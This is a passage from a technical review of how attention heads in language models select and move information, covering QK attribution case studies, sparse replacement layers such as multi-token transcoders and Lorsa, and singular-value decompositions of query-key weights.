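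They also looked at how the model answers "grand" (big) when a French sentence asks for the opposite of "petit" (small). The earlier graph had edges from features for smallness to features for largeness, and Ameisen and colleagues had guessed that special heads reverse the meaning. The loadings did point to a limited set of heads. Turning down features for "opposite" on the query side made the model predict "petit" or synonyms such as "faible" (weak). Turning down features for adjectives on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

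Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, studied an English version of this task in the small model GPT-2. Their results suggest that loadings are often much less concentrated. They trained the model further with a penalty on every connection between two positions, while keeping its prediction loss close to the original (3.50 instead of 3.48). Only 0.22 percent of the connections remained. In the sparse model, five heads accounted for 80 percent of the attribution from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. Over ten graphs, the ordinary model needed 3.4 times as many heads to explain 90 percent of an edge, and 16.1 times as many pairs of positions within heads.

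In an ordinary model, a researcher may have to read the QK attributions of dozens of heads to explain one edge. Sparse training makes this easier, but the explanation then applies to the retrained model, which may not work the way the original did. Draye and colleagues think their circuit agrees with the one Kamath and colleagues found, but the agreement is loose. In the sparse GPT-2, "opposite" features act mainly on the keys, and features for bracketed tokens drive the queries, whereas the intervention on Claude 3.5 Haiku targeted "opposite" features on the query side.

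### Choosing the right answer

On the multiple-choice prompt about World War II, the loadings led the researchers to a fairly small group of heads. In these heads, key-side features for a correct answer interacted with the query-side bias and with query-side features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The heads thus tend to attend to correct answers at all times, and more strongly when the context requires one. The researchers tested this by turning the correct-answer feature down on the tokens of option B and up on those of option A or C, and report that this validated the mechanism.

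The graph suggests that the correct-answer features arise from features for 1945 as the end of the war, together with features for the end of the war in the question. But error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens, so Kamath and colleagues could not work out how the model recognises the right year.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, applies the same approach to a larger set of questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent when the question followed a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer. The correct-answer feature was still more active on the right option than the wrong one in about 93 percent of cases, so the model generally seemed to represent which answer was correct. But the heads that select an answer often attended to the wrong one.

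The QK attributions suggested why. A query feature associated with refusing a request and offering an alternative had a strongly negative interaction with key features for harmful phrases. In a typical answer-selecting head, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. The refusal feature's direct interaction with the correct-answer features was negligible. Suppressing the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93 percent, even when it was suppressed only on the query side of some middle-layer heads.

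Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option did not consistently restore the right answer. If only this pair of features mattered, it should have worked as well as suppressing the other feature, because a product is zero when either factor is zero. Anthropic suggests that information about harm may be spread over several features and many layers. Error terms also interact with the refusal feature in ways the researchers have not fully characterised.

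### Checking whether a banana is yellow

In the most surprising case study, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked if a banana is yellow and "No" when asked if it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the color of a banana first and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

Tracing back from "Yes" leads to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing back from "No" leads to one for discordant statements. Both receive strong input from features on the token "banana". These inputs differ somewhat between the two prompts, but the differences don't explain why the answers differ. However, different heads carry the edges in the two prompts. The researchers call the group in the yellow case concordance heads and the group in the red case discordance heads.

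The QK attributions show what determines whether the concordance heads or the discordance heads attend to "banana". The features for the stated color are on the query side and those for "banana" are on the key side. The pair of banana and yellow raises the score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads, and the pair of banana and red does the opposite. Each group's OV circuit then writes its own signal about whether the color matches. An ordinary attribution graph would not show this because it does not separate the heads.

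On the yellow prompt, the researchers turned down one feature for yellow and turned up one for red on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also flip an answer. Turning a "No" into a "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than turning a "Yes" into a "No" through the discordance heads. This may be because several concordance heads check different aspects of a statement, and a "Yes" requires a match on all of them.

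The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ provide evidence that doesn't depend on the dictionary of features. They are mostly positive in concordance heads and mostly negative in discordance heads. A positive eigenvalue means that the score rises when both positions contain the same direction, so similarity raises the score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads. The same heads also distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. In this case, query features for numbers that differ by 5 interact with features for the second number, and again there was no clear sign that the model computed the sum first. It is still unknown how many other kinds of property these heads can check.

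### Competition, position and error

All of these explanations concern scores, whereas what a head moves depends on the attention pattern. For any two key positions, softmax gives

$$\ln \frac{A(q,k_1)}{A(q,k_2)} = s(q,k_1) - s(q,k_2)$$

Both scores on the right are sums over pairs of features, so subtracting one list of attributions from the other explains exactly why the head attended more to one position than to the other. A pair that contributes equally to both scores cancels out, even if it tops both lists. But explaining why a query attends to one key out of 1,000 takes 999 such comparisons. Kamath and colleagues noticed some inhibitory effects among the attributions but can find them only by manual inspection.

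Explaining attention scores by pairs of features also leaves out word order. In a model with rotary embeddings, the interaction between two features becomes $d_i^\top W_Q^\top R_\tau W_K\, d_j$, which changes with the distance $\tau$ between the tokens. The same pair could then raise the score of a nearby token and lower that of a distant one. The features alone cannot account for this, because the rotation isn't in the residual stream. This probably matters for induction. If a text mentions several people with titles, the head that prepares "Sally" should attend to the most recent title, but the case study does not explain how.

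Error terms have no description, so a score that relies on them stays partly unexplained, but the method shows how much. Lee and colleagues, who look for low-dimensional subspaces instead of using a dictionary, can also state how much of a score their components fail to explain.

### The same heads on ordinary text

An attention head that selects answers on a multiple-choice prompt may do something else on most other texts. In 2026, Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool for browsing a head's attention patterns over a large and varied dataset and computing QK attributions for any pair of tokens. They conclude that a head's behavior on a narrow task rarely matches its general behavior.

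Explanations by feature pairs worked best for induction heads. Those in early layers often match literal repetitions, while some in the middle layers match more abstract patterns. One middle-layer head matches rhymes. From the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" because a query feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line interacts with a key feature for a line break after the same sound. It then copies the line break as a literal induction head would, so only its QK circuit is unusual.

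For the head that connects the two parts of a four-digit year, the attributions were correct but incomplete. In a year such as 1776, they pair a key feature for the token "1" with a query feature for the three digits after it. This suggests that the head responds to every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown this limit, so convincing explanations of individual examples did not predict how the head would behave on new ones.

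On ordinary text, the examples on which the answer-selecting head was most active included sentiment classification and dialogues between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. Each type of example involved its own set of features, but in all of them a key feature marks some content as relevant, and a query feature indicates that the model is about to produce content of that kind. Features for different sorts of relevant content are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single, very general behavior. They are not fully convinced, since they surveyed only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test.

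They had more success testing a head that attends to the odd one out. They generated 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own cities. The query and key weights cause this. In the residual stream, the vectors of a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (on a scale from −1 to 1). After the query and key weights, the average is −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for cities elsewhere.

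Even so, many of the head's ordinary examples made little sense. In one, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". The QK attributions showed a feature for Zambia at "a", where an earlier head had put it after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. The text was about a trip to Zambia, so Ivory Coast did not match. Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, while replacing it with 51 other African countries gave a median of 0.27. The tokens alone could not have explained this case. But the researchers believe that suppressing attention to matching places is only part of what the head does, and they could not describe the rest.

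### From pairs of features to rules

Since the interaction $d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j$ does not depend on the prompt, it should be possible to describe a head without collecting examples first. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, computed the interactions between all pairs of features in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models, for the heads in the layer after each autoencoder. They then applied softmax over the whole dictionary, as if every feature were a separate key position. They used the results to flag query features that give more than 95 percent of their attention to ten key features in at least one head, and key features that receive a lot of attention from several query features.

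The flagged features affected attention when the models ran. In 93 to 100 percent of comparisons, deleting a flagged query feature changed the relevant attention weights more than deleting an unflagged feature of similar size at the same position. For key features, the range was 88 to 98 percent. These tests used the prompt on which each feature was most active, so they are weak evidence about its effect on typical text. The softmax over the dictionary also compares features that may never occur in the same text. Liu and Deng show that weights can identify features that matter for attention, but this does not yet describe what a head does.

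Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, attempted such a description for GPT-2 small. They trained an autoencoder on the output of every head and tried to predict when each output feature would be active from the features that enter the head. They distinguish three kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Condition | Example |
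|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | A key feature appears earlier and a query feature appears now | "If" … "then" activates the output feature |
| Absence | Another key feature draws attention away | "://" … "com" activates the output feature, unless "twitter" is also present |
| Counting | The effect depends on how often something appears | Activation tends to rise as "games" recurs |

The 24,576 input features form about 604 million possible pairs of a key feature and a query feature. To narrow these down, the researchers took the 100 key features that would most strongly activate the output feature if the head attended to them. For each key feature, they took the 100 query features that interacted with it most strongly, which left 10,000 candidate pairs. They ranked these pairs by their weights or by gradients on a small amount of text.

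About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, and sometimes one rule explained most of a feature's activity. In higher layers, features needed more rules and the fit was worse. The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to distinguish the texts that activate a feature most from random texts that don't activate it at all. Random texts seldom resemble the activating ones, so a rule that is too broad would rarely fail.

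The absence rules illustrate the competition that QK attributions on a single pair of positions leave out. In the URL example, "twitter" has almost no direct effect on the output feature. But it interacts more strongly with "com" than "://" does (0.097 against 0.079), so it takes attention away from "://", which would have activated the feature. Someone who read only activating examples would conclude that the feature marks the end of URLs and have no reason to suspect an exception. Friedman and colleagues found such distractors for most of the features they had described by skip-grams. For the first layer they give two figures, over a fourth and over a third, and the share grows in higher layers. In the first layer they also inserted distracting words into texts that matched a skip-gram, and the output feature became less active with each added copy. In natural texts, the distractor appears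 in only 5 to 25 percent of the cases that match the skip-gram.

Their search never considers a feature that only attracts attention, like the marker feature in the earlier worked example. It begins with key features that activate the output feature and assumes that the same features also attract the head's attention. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that, for example, position might determine where a head attends while the word's meaning determines what it copies. They also doubt that features from an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct the residual stream are the best units for describing attention. They suggest that training the features on both sides of an attention layer together, with a penalty that favors short rules, might be more promising.

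## Training sparse replacements for attention layers

QK attribution leaves the heads as they are and explains their attention scores using features from autoencoders trained only to reconstruct the residual stream. Another option is to train a dictionary on the attention layer itself, in the hope that its parts will be simpler than heads. Researchers have tried at least seven such designs since 2024. Whether a design can explain why the layer attends to particular tokens depends mostly on where its attention patterns come from.

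| Design | What goes in | What it tries to reproduce | Can it explain selection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | The layer's output at one position | The same output | No, the output already contains the effect of the patterns |
| Value SAE | Value vectors of several heads at one position | The same vectors | No, it has no attention patterns |
| Multi-token transcoder | The residual stream at all positions | The layer's output, or the stream after the layer | No, it combines the original heads' patterns |
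| Attention replacement layer | The residual stream at all positions | The layer's output | In principle, through its own simple QK circuits |
| QK diagonalization | Query and key vectors | The attention pattern | In principle, through matched query and key features |
| Bilinear query-key dictionary | The residual stream at all positions | The attention patterns | In principle, through a table of feature pairs |
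| Lorsa | The residual stream at all positions | The layer's output | Partly, through QK circuits as large as the original ones |

### Autoencoders on outputs and values

The attention-output SAE is the simplest design and dates from 2024. It reads the sum of all the heads' outputs at one position and rebuilds it from a few features. If feature $i$ reads along the direction $e_i$, its activation at position $q$ is

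$$f_i(q) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h \sum_{k \le q} A_h(q,k)\; e_i^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, x_k + b_i\Big)$$

Each term in the double sum belongs to one head and one earlier position, so a researcher can see where a feature's activation came from. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this technique direct feature attribution. In the Aunt Sally example, it could show that the name came from the "Sally" position and which heads brought it. But the formula takes the attention weight $A_h(q,k)$ as given, just as an attribution graph does.

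Jermyn and colleagues tried these autoencoders too, in preliminary experiments that Anthropic published in April 2025. The features were broadly interpretable and included some for induction. Adding them to attribution graphs showed in which layer and at which position attention had acted. This improved the graphs less than the researchers had expected, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from it.

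Attention-output SAEs also had many dead features, meaning features that are never active. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, traced this to the shape of the data. They collected 10 million activation vectors, computed the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the resulting matrix (roughly, how much the vectors vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions), and calculated its effective rank:

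$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The effective rank of a set of vectors is 2 if they vary equally along two directions and not at all along the others. The effective rank of attention outputs was about 60 percent of the full dimension, compared with about 90 percent for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the top 39 percent of directions in the attention output recovered over 99 percent of the model's performance, while MLP outputs needed 95 percent of directions. The low rank of attention outputs comes largely from the matrix $W_O$. The heads write to overlapping subspaces, though in principle they could write to separate ones that fill the whole residual stream.

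Attention outputs vary mostly within a subspace, so a feature that starts training in a random direction may point mostly outside it and may never become active. Wang and colleagues started the features inside this subspace. Together with an optimiser designed for sparse updates, this cut the share of dead features from 87 percent to below 1 percent in a dictionary of a million features. Many dead features in an attention dictionary can therefore result from poor training, and they do not show that the layer has little to represent. Several of the later designs also had many dead features.

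The input to a value SAE is the concatenated value vectors of several heads at one position, taken before the heads move information between positions. Jermyn and colleagues trained one on layer 4 of an 18-layer model, one on layer 10, and one on both layers together. They chose layers 4 and 10 because those had the clearest induction heads. At equal error, the two-layer SAE had about half the combined L0 of the two single-layer SAEs.

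The researchers see this as significant evidence that attention represents things across layers, but it is weaker evidence that heads in the two layers work together. The residual stream carries features forward, so the values in layers 4 and 10 may contain much the same information about a token. One feature could then replace two, which would halve the L0 even if the heads in the two layers attended to completely different positions.

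### Features that several heads carry

The multi-token transcoder was the most successful design in Anthropic's report. It learns what an attention layer moves and which heads move it. An encoder first computes an activation $a_i(k)$ for each feature at each position. Each feature also has a head-loading vector, a fixed list of numbers $\lambda_{ih}$ that says how much it uses each head $h$. The feature's own attention pattern is the corresponding combination of the original patterns:

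$$P_i(q,k) = \lambda_{i0}\,[q = k] + \sum_h \lambda_{ih} A_h(q,k)$$

The term in square brackets is 1 when the two positions are the same and 0 otherwise. It allows a feature to stay where it is, as the features of an ordinary transcoder do. The predicted output, leaving out biases, is

$$\hat y(q) = \sum_i d_i \sum_{k \le q} P_i(q,k)\, a_i(k)$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that the feature writes. The training loss combines squared error with a penalty on the activations, and a second penalty prevents dead features.

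Such a combination can isolate a behaviour that no single head has. Suppose a feature is active on two names in a text. One head gives each name a weight of 0.5, and another gives 0.5 to the second name and the rest to tokens where the feature is inactive. With loadings of 1 and −1, the weights on the second name cancel, and the feature moves information only from the first. Negative loadings also let features do things that attention patterns cannot. For example, many features in the trained transcoders attended to the current token and subtracted the previous one. Jermyn and colleagues do not know what this is for, but compare it to edge detection in images.

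The transcoders trained on the 18-layer model had 100,000 features. One feature attended to whatever broke a pattern, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. Another tracked negative sentiment that was about to be negated, and its sign flipped after the negation. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction, and several of these features often had almost identical loadings.

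To test for attention superposition, the researchers trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed 2 to 4 times the L0 to reach the same error. For example, if three heads carry the same feature between the same positions, a multi-head dictionary can describe this with one active feature, but a single-head dictionary needs three. The single-head version's features also more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated.

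Jermyn and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence for attention superposition, which seems about right. A feature that can use any mixture of heads has more freedom to fit the data, so it would probably do somewhat better even without superposition. The result also does not show whether several heads are doing the same job or each doing parts of many jobs. Only the second case would closely resemble superposition in neurons.

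The researchers also tested whether the choice of features should depend on how they move. They trained an ordinary SAE, froze its features, and then trained a single-head transcoder to move them. Compared with a transcoder that learned its own features, this combination did somewhat better when very few features were active, but otherwise did about as well or substantially worse. Its features were also harder to interpret. These results suggest that what a head selects and what it moves are linked in practice, even though the QK and OV circuits have separate weights. They also support Friedman and colleagues' doubts about using residual-stream features to describe attention.

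Jermyn and colleagues had expected the features to fall into two groups. A head that makes one particular word more likely to follow another particular word needs to move only one dimension of information, whereas induction has to move many because it can copy any token. Since a multi-token transcoder gives each feature one output direction, a behaviour with many dimensions should appear as a large cluster of features with similar head loadings. But cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, with no gap between small and large. The two-layer value SAE gave a similar result. Attention may have no natural unit with a fixed number of dimensions, which would make it hard to choose a size for the parts of a dictionary.

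Multi-token transcoders take the attention patterns $A_h$ from the model, so they cannot explain those patterns. For many features this does not matter much, since a researcher can look at examples and see what their patterns have in common, but it does matter in cases such as the multiple-choice question about World War II.

### A wide layer of simple heads

Anthropic first tried a more ambitious approach, the attention replacement layer. It has many more heads than the original layer and is trained to produce the same output from the same input. The replacement computes its own attention patterns, so if its heads had simple QK circuits, it would explain how attention selects which tokens to read from, as well as what information it moves.

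The difficulty is to say what "simple" should mean. One head could perform several unrelated jobs, which training should split up, but splitting induction into a separate head for every word would be no improvement. Jermyn and colleagues found a penalty that favours the right outcome in both cases. For each head it is

$$\big(\|W_{QK}\|_* \, \|W_{OV}\|_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

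where $\|W\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values.

This example uses $\beta = 0.75$ and assumes that all the nonzero singular values are 1. Four independent rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and B appears now, predict C" each need one dimension in the QK circuit and one in the OV circuit. If a single head implements all four rules, both circuits have a nuclear norm of 4, so the penalty is $(4 \times 4)^{0.75} = 8$. Four separate heads have a penalty of 1 each, so splitting the rules lowers the total to 4. An induction head that compares tokens along four dimensions and copies four dimensions of information also has a penalty of 8. Splitting it into four heads that each copy one dimension raises the total to $4 \times 4^{0.75}$, or about 11.3, because every head still needs the complete four-dimensional comparison. The limits on $\beta$ follow from the same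 calculation, because splitting the rules no longer lowers the penalty at $\beta = 0.5$ and splitting the induction head no longer raises it at $\beta = 1$.

In practice, some heads in the replacement layer implemented rules of this kind and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were always messy. The researchers think this was most likely because they had not optimised the training well. There were many settings to choose, scaling to large numbers of heads was hard, and they had no clear metric for comparing runs. They still believed the approach could probably work, but turned to simpler experiments on one part of the problem at a time.

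### Two attempts to rebuild attention patterns

One of these experiments, QK diagonalization, addresses selection directly. It passes a head's query vectors through one encoder and its key vectors through another, which gives a list of query features $u_i(q)$ and a list of key features $v_i(k)$. Each query feature interacts only with the key feature that has the same number:

$$\hat s(q,k) = \sum_i u_i(q)\, v_i(k)$$

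Softmax turns these scores into an attention pattern. Training reduces the squared difference between this pattern and the head's real one, plus penalties that keep the features sparse. The name comes from a table of all possible interactions, with query features as rows and key features as columns, in which only the diagonal is filled. If a hundred query features and a hundred key features are active, at most a hundred products contribute to a score, rather than ten thousand.

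A useful sparse explanation should have far fewer terms than the head's own computation. The score is a dot product of two vectors, so it is already a sum of $d_{\text{head}}$ products, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the head dimension. Jermyn and colleagues wanted a normalised error of about 0.25 or less with an L0 far below $d_{\text{head}}$. They found this target hard to reach with a single product per feature.

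The method fell short in much the same way in almost every variation. About a thousand induction features made nearly all the contribution, and the others added almost nothing, however many the researchers included. The features that contributed were typically quite interpretable and included induction on surnames, on syllables starting with a C or a K, and on words for directions. The other features were usually dead when the researchers trained on one head at a time. When they trained on all the heads in a layer, those features were active but tended to cancel out, with about half raising the attention scores and half lowering them. In an ordinary autoencoder, adding features reduces the error at a given L0, but here it did not.

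The report offers two explanations. The problem may be the architecture, because a reasonable number of single products may be unable to describe how attention patterns form, or it may be the training. The researchers suspected the architecture and began to test features that have several dimensions on each side and interact through a dot product.

There is good reason to suspect the architecture. Induction suits a diagonal table unusually well, because each token identity on the query side has to match the same identity on the key side. Other kinds of selection need not be one-to-one. If several query features each interact with several key features at different strengths, a diagonal table has to either list the pairs separately, which raises the L0, or mix the features together, which makes them harder to interpret. Kamath and colleagues later found that even one score in the Aunt Mary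 Sue case needed at least two separate comparisons.

But training problems could have some of the same effects. Dead features were also common in attention-output SAEs until Wang and colleagues changed how training began, although nobody has shown that a similar change would fix QK diagonalization. The features that cancel each other are harder to attribute to the architecture, because they raise the L0 without reducing the error, and a well-trained dictionary should not contain them.

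An earlier experiment helps separate the two explanations. In *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (July 2024), Wynroe and Sharkey trained query and key dictionaries for three layers of GPT-2 small, but let any query feature interact with any key feature. Each dictionary had 2,400 features and served all 12 heads in its layer.

The researchers trained the dictionaries mainly to reproduce attention patterns, because much of the variation in the scores has no effect. Suppose a head gives two positions scores of 8 and 0. If the second score falls to −4, the weight on the first position changes by only about 0.0003. A dictionary that had to reproduce the queries and keys exactly would use features to represent such differences. When they briefly tried this, they needed about 16,000 features for comparably accurate patterns.

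In a second step, they computed how strongly each query feature interacts with each key feature in each head, giving a table of 2,400 × 2,400 × 12 entries, or about 69 million. They then learned a mask that removes entries while keeping the attention patterns close to the originals. The mask kept only 25,000 to 51,000 entries. On average, just 14 to 20 features were active in each dictionary. Using the rebuilt patterns in the model recovered almost all of the performance lost when the patterns are removed, but the researchers note that this is a fairly easy test because removing them does not hurt the model very much.

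The surviving entries make up less than 0.1 percent of all entries, but this figure overstates the sparsity because it counts entries for dead features, which can never affect a score. Between 80 and 95 percent of the features in each dictionary were dead, which leaves at most 480 live features on each side. These can form at most 2.8 million entries, and the survivors are at least about 1 percent of them. If only 120 features were alive on each side, the share could be as high as 30 percent.

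Even so, this experiment shows that a small number of features can reproduce attention patterns quite well if the pairs are not restricted to a diagonal. That fits the view that single matched products were the main problem in QK diagonalization, but does not prove it, because the models and accuracy measures differed, and Wynroe and Sharkey also used extra losses to stabilise training.

Their features explain some familiar behaviour. In one head that copies names, the query-key feature pair that contributed most included a key feature for names. Another query feature, active on titles that should precede a name, also attended to this key feature. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 may have several heads for moving names because each specialises in some of the contexts where names must be moved. Many other features and pairs remained opaque.

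Some of the features were also active on a large share of tokens. One of the densest query features made several heads attend to the first token of the text, which may switch those heads off. If so, the feature would have to be active often, and a penalty on frequent activation could remove a feature the model needs.

Like QK attribution, a single table of pairs is harder to use in models with rotary position embeddings than in GPT-2, which adds information about word order to the residual stream. The table could also become too large, because training the mask starts from every entry, and dictionaries ten times as large would need a table a hundred times as large.

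### Lorsa

In April 2025, He and colleagues introduced Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. Like Anthropic's attention replacement layer, it has thousands of heads that learn to reproduce the output of an ordinary attention layer. The main difference is that Lorsa doesn't try to make the QK circuits simple. It limits what each head can move and how many heads can be active at a position.

A Lorsa head $h$ reads one number from each earlier position, the projection of the residual stream onto a direction $w_v^h$. It takes the average of these numbers, weighted by its attention pattern, and writes the result along a single direction $w_o^h$:

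$$z_h(q) = \sum_{k \le q} A_h(q,k)\,\big(w_v^h \cdot x_k\big), \qquad \hat y(q) = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{TopK}} z_h(q)\, w_o^h$$

As in a TopK SAE, only the heads with the $K$ largest values of $z_h$ contribute at a given position. The training loss is only the error in the output. For each layer of Pythia-160M, a small model with 12 heads per layer, He and colleagues trained about 6,000 Lorsa heads, of which 64 are active per token. For each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 heads per layer, they trained about 32,000, of which 128 are active per token.

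Ideally, the QK circuit of each Lorsa head would have only one dimension too. But the output became much less accurate when the researchers reduced the dimension of the queries and keys below that of the original heads, which is 64 in Pythia-160M. They therefore kept the full dimension and, to save parameters, made groups of Lorsa heads share the same query and key weights, and so the same attention pattern. In Pythia-160M, each group has 64 heads. If the residual stream has dimension $D$, a group's query and key matrices have $2 \times 64 \times D$ parameters, or $2D$ per head. The two directions $w_v$ and $w_o$ bring the total to $4D$ per head, the same as for a head with its own one-dimensional QK circuit.

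At a fixed budget, halving the dimension of the queries and keys also halves the number of heads that must share the same queries and keys, so the layer has twice as many separate attention patterns. Below 64 dimensions, the extra patterns did not make up for the lost dimensions. He et al. suggest that the QK circuits of individual attention behaviours may have several dimensions, and that induction, for example, may need many features of the form "the previous token is X". This independently supports Anthropic's suspicion about single products.

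He and colleagues acknowledge that sharing raises doubts about whether the heads can be understood independently. The 64 heads in a group attend to the same positions with the same weights, so they differ only in what they read and write there. One Lorsa head in Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you" because its value direction reads features for "you" and "your", even if its attention pattern also supports induction on other words. The usual display of a Lorsa head multiplies the attention weight by the value at each position, so a broad attention pattern can look narrow.

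He and colleagues also tested whether Lorsa learns anything about selection that the original heads don't already have. With the query and key weights fixed to those of the original heads, 12.4 percent of the output variance stayed unexplained. With weights trained from a random start, the figure was 11.3 percent. They conclude that Lorsa learns something new. But the difference is small, so the original attention patterns are nearly as good for this purpose, and most of Lorsa's accuracy comes from splitting up the information the heads move.

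### How well Lorsa describes attention

To measure interpretability, He and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write a description of each head from examples and then predict the head's behaviour on other texts. They compared Lorsa with attention-output SAEs of the same size in each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M. The two measures were how well GPT-4o predicted where a unit is active and how well it predicted which earlier tokens contribute to its activation. Lorsa scored higher in 6 of the 24 comparisons, lower in 3, and about the same in 15, so its heads are roughly as easy to describe as SAE features. Neither measure tests an explanation of why a head attended to those tokens.

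Lorsa has larger errors than an SAE, which is expected because an SAE receives the vector it has to rebuild. The two methods' errors also tend to be large on the same tokens and to point in similar directions. Both methods may miss the same part of what attention does, perhaps because it is very rare or because a few active directions cannot represent it. Most of the Lorsa heads were inactive. Wang and colleagues later showed that their method of initializing features in the right subspace also leaves fewer units inactive in sparse replacement layers.

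The heads that do work show in detail how information moves between tokens. When Llama-3.1-8B calculates 36 + 62, three Lorsa heads bring information about the first number to the equals sign. One is active when this number is between 27 and 43, one when it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and one when it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three other heads identify 62 in the same way. Another group of heads carries the topic of a text, such as the presidency, from a few keywords to all the tokens that follow. In the conference version of the paper, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also describe induction heads that match characters within words rather than whole tokens.

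Lorsa also gives a more direct estimate of how often behaviours are spread over heads. For each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M, the researchers counted the original heads needed to account for 90 percent of its output. About half of the Lorsa heads needed one original head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and an eighth needed more than three. These figures are from the appendix of the 2025 paper and disagree with its main text, which puts the share spread over several heads at about 25 percent. The appendix figures give an average of at least 1.9 original heads per Lorsa head. This is close to the low end of the range reported by Jermyn and colleagues, who found that L0 was 2 to 4 times higher for single-head features in a different model.

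These two results make it fairly likely that many attention behaviours involve several heads. They are weaker evidence for superposition in the strict sense, where a layer performs more computations than it has heads. For example, the induction head for "you" draws almost equally on two original heads that both perform induction in general, so those two could simply be duplicates. Weight decompositions, whose pieces can also span heads, are a separate way to study the question.

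### Complete replacement models

Lorsa replaces attention layers and transcoders replace MLPs, so together they can replace all the layers of a transformer. He et al. first tried this on a two-layer toy model. They obtained a clear graph of induction and explained its attention scores by multiplying pairs of features through the QK circuits. The model was too small to show much else.

The same research group, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, extended the idea to larger models. According to the documentation for its software, *Llamascopium*, the group introduced these "complete replacement models" in February 2026. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues announced a public tool for circuit tracing with attention, which uses one of these models for Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* hosts the dictionaries, which have about 16,000 Lorsa heads per layer, with 64 active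 at a time.

In these graphs, Lorsa heads appear as nodes beside the transcoder features. An edge that passed through an unknown mixture of heads in an ordinary attribution graph can pass through a node with its own description. Selecting a Lorsa node also shows which query features and key features contributed most to its attention score, individually and in pairs. The same tool can therefore be used to study both where attention goes and what information it moves, for one small unit instead of a whole attention head.

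But this explanation of which positions a head attends to applies to Lorsa's own QK circuits, and training only requires Lorsa to match the original layer's output. If two earlier positions contain the same information, a Lorsa head could attend to one while the original head attends to the other, without changing the output. A convincing list of feature pairs could then explain a choice the original model never made. Ruling this out would require comparing the attention patterns or changing the proposed features in the original model. The sparse post-training of Draye and colleagues avoids this particular mismatch because it changes the model's own attention.

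### Why success on outputs does not carry over to scores

Dictionaries for attention outputs work reasonably well, but this is only weak evidence about whether selection is sparse. Attention-output SAEs and multi-token transcoders use the original attention patterns, and Lorsa works only with QK circuits at least as large as the original ones. In each case, the sparsity is in the information the layer moves, which is the easier part to describe once the attention pattern is known.

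Selection may still be sparse even though QK diagonalization failed. Wynroe and Sharkey needed only a few active features on the query and key sides to reproduce attention patterns in GPT-2. The assumption that failed was the stronger one that each query feature interacts with a single key feature. Lorsa's accuracy also fell when its QK circuits had too few dimensions, which is further evidence against one-to-one pairing. QK circuits may therefore divide more naturally into parts in which a small group of query directions interacts with a small group of key directions. Lee and colleagues look for such subspaces directly.

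The singular value decomposition of $W_Q^\top W_K$ expresses any QK circuit exactly as a sum of products, without training a dictionary. Each product pairs one query direction with one key direction, and the sum needs no more terms than the head has dimensions. The full sum is no sparser than the head itself, but most of its terms might be negligible for a given pair of tokens. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that in language models, a few singular vectors often account for most of a head's relative attention to a token when the features the head responds to are present.

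## Splitting query-key weights into singular vectors and low-rank subspaces

The singular value decomposition is the simplest way to split a head's query-key weights into rank-one pieces. It writes the matrix as

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

where $r$ is at most the head dimension, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are positive numbers. The query directions $u_i$ are all at right angles to one another, and so are the key directions $v_i$. The attention score then becomes

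$$s(q,k) = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i \cdot x_q)(v_i \cdot x_k)$$

Each query direction interacts with only one key direction, as in QK diagonalization.

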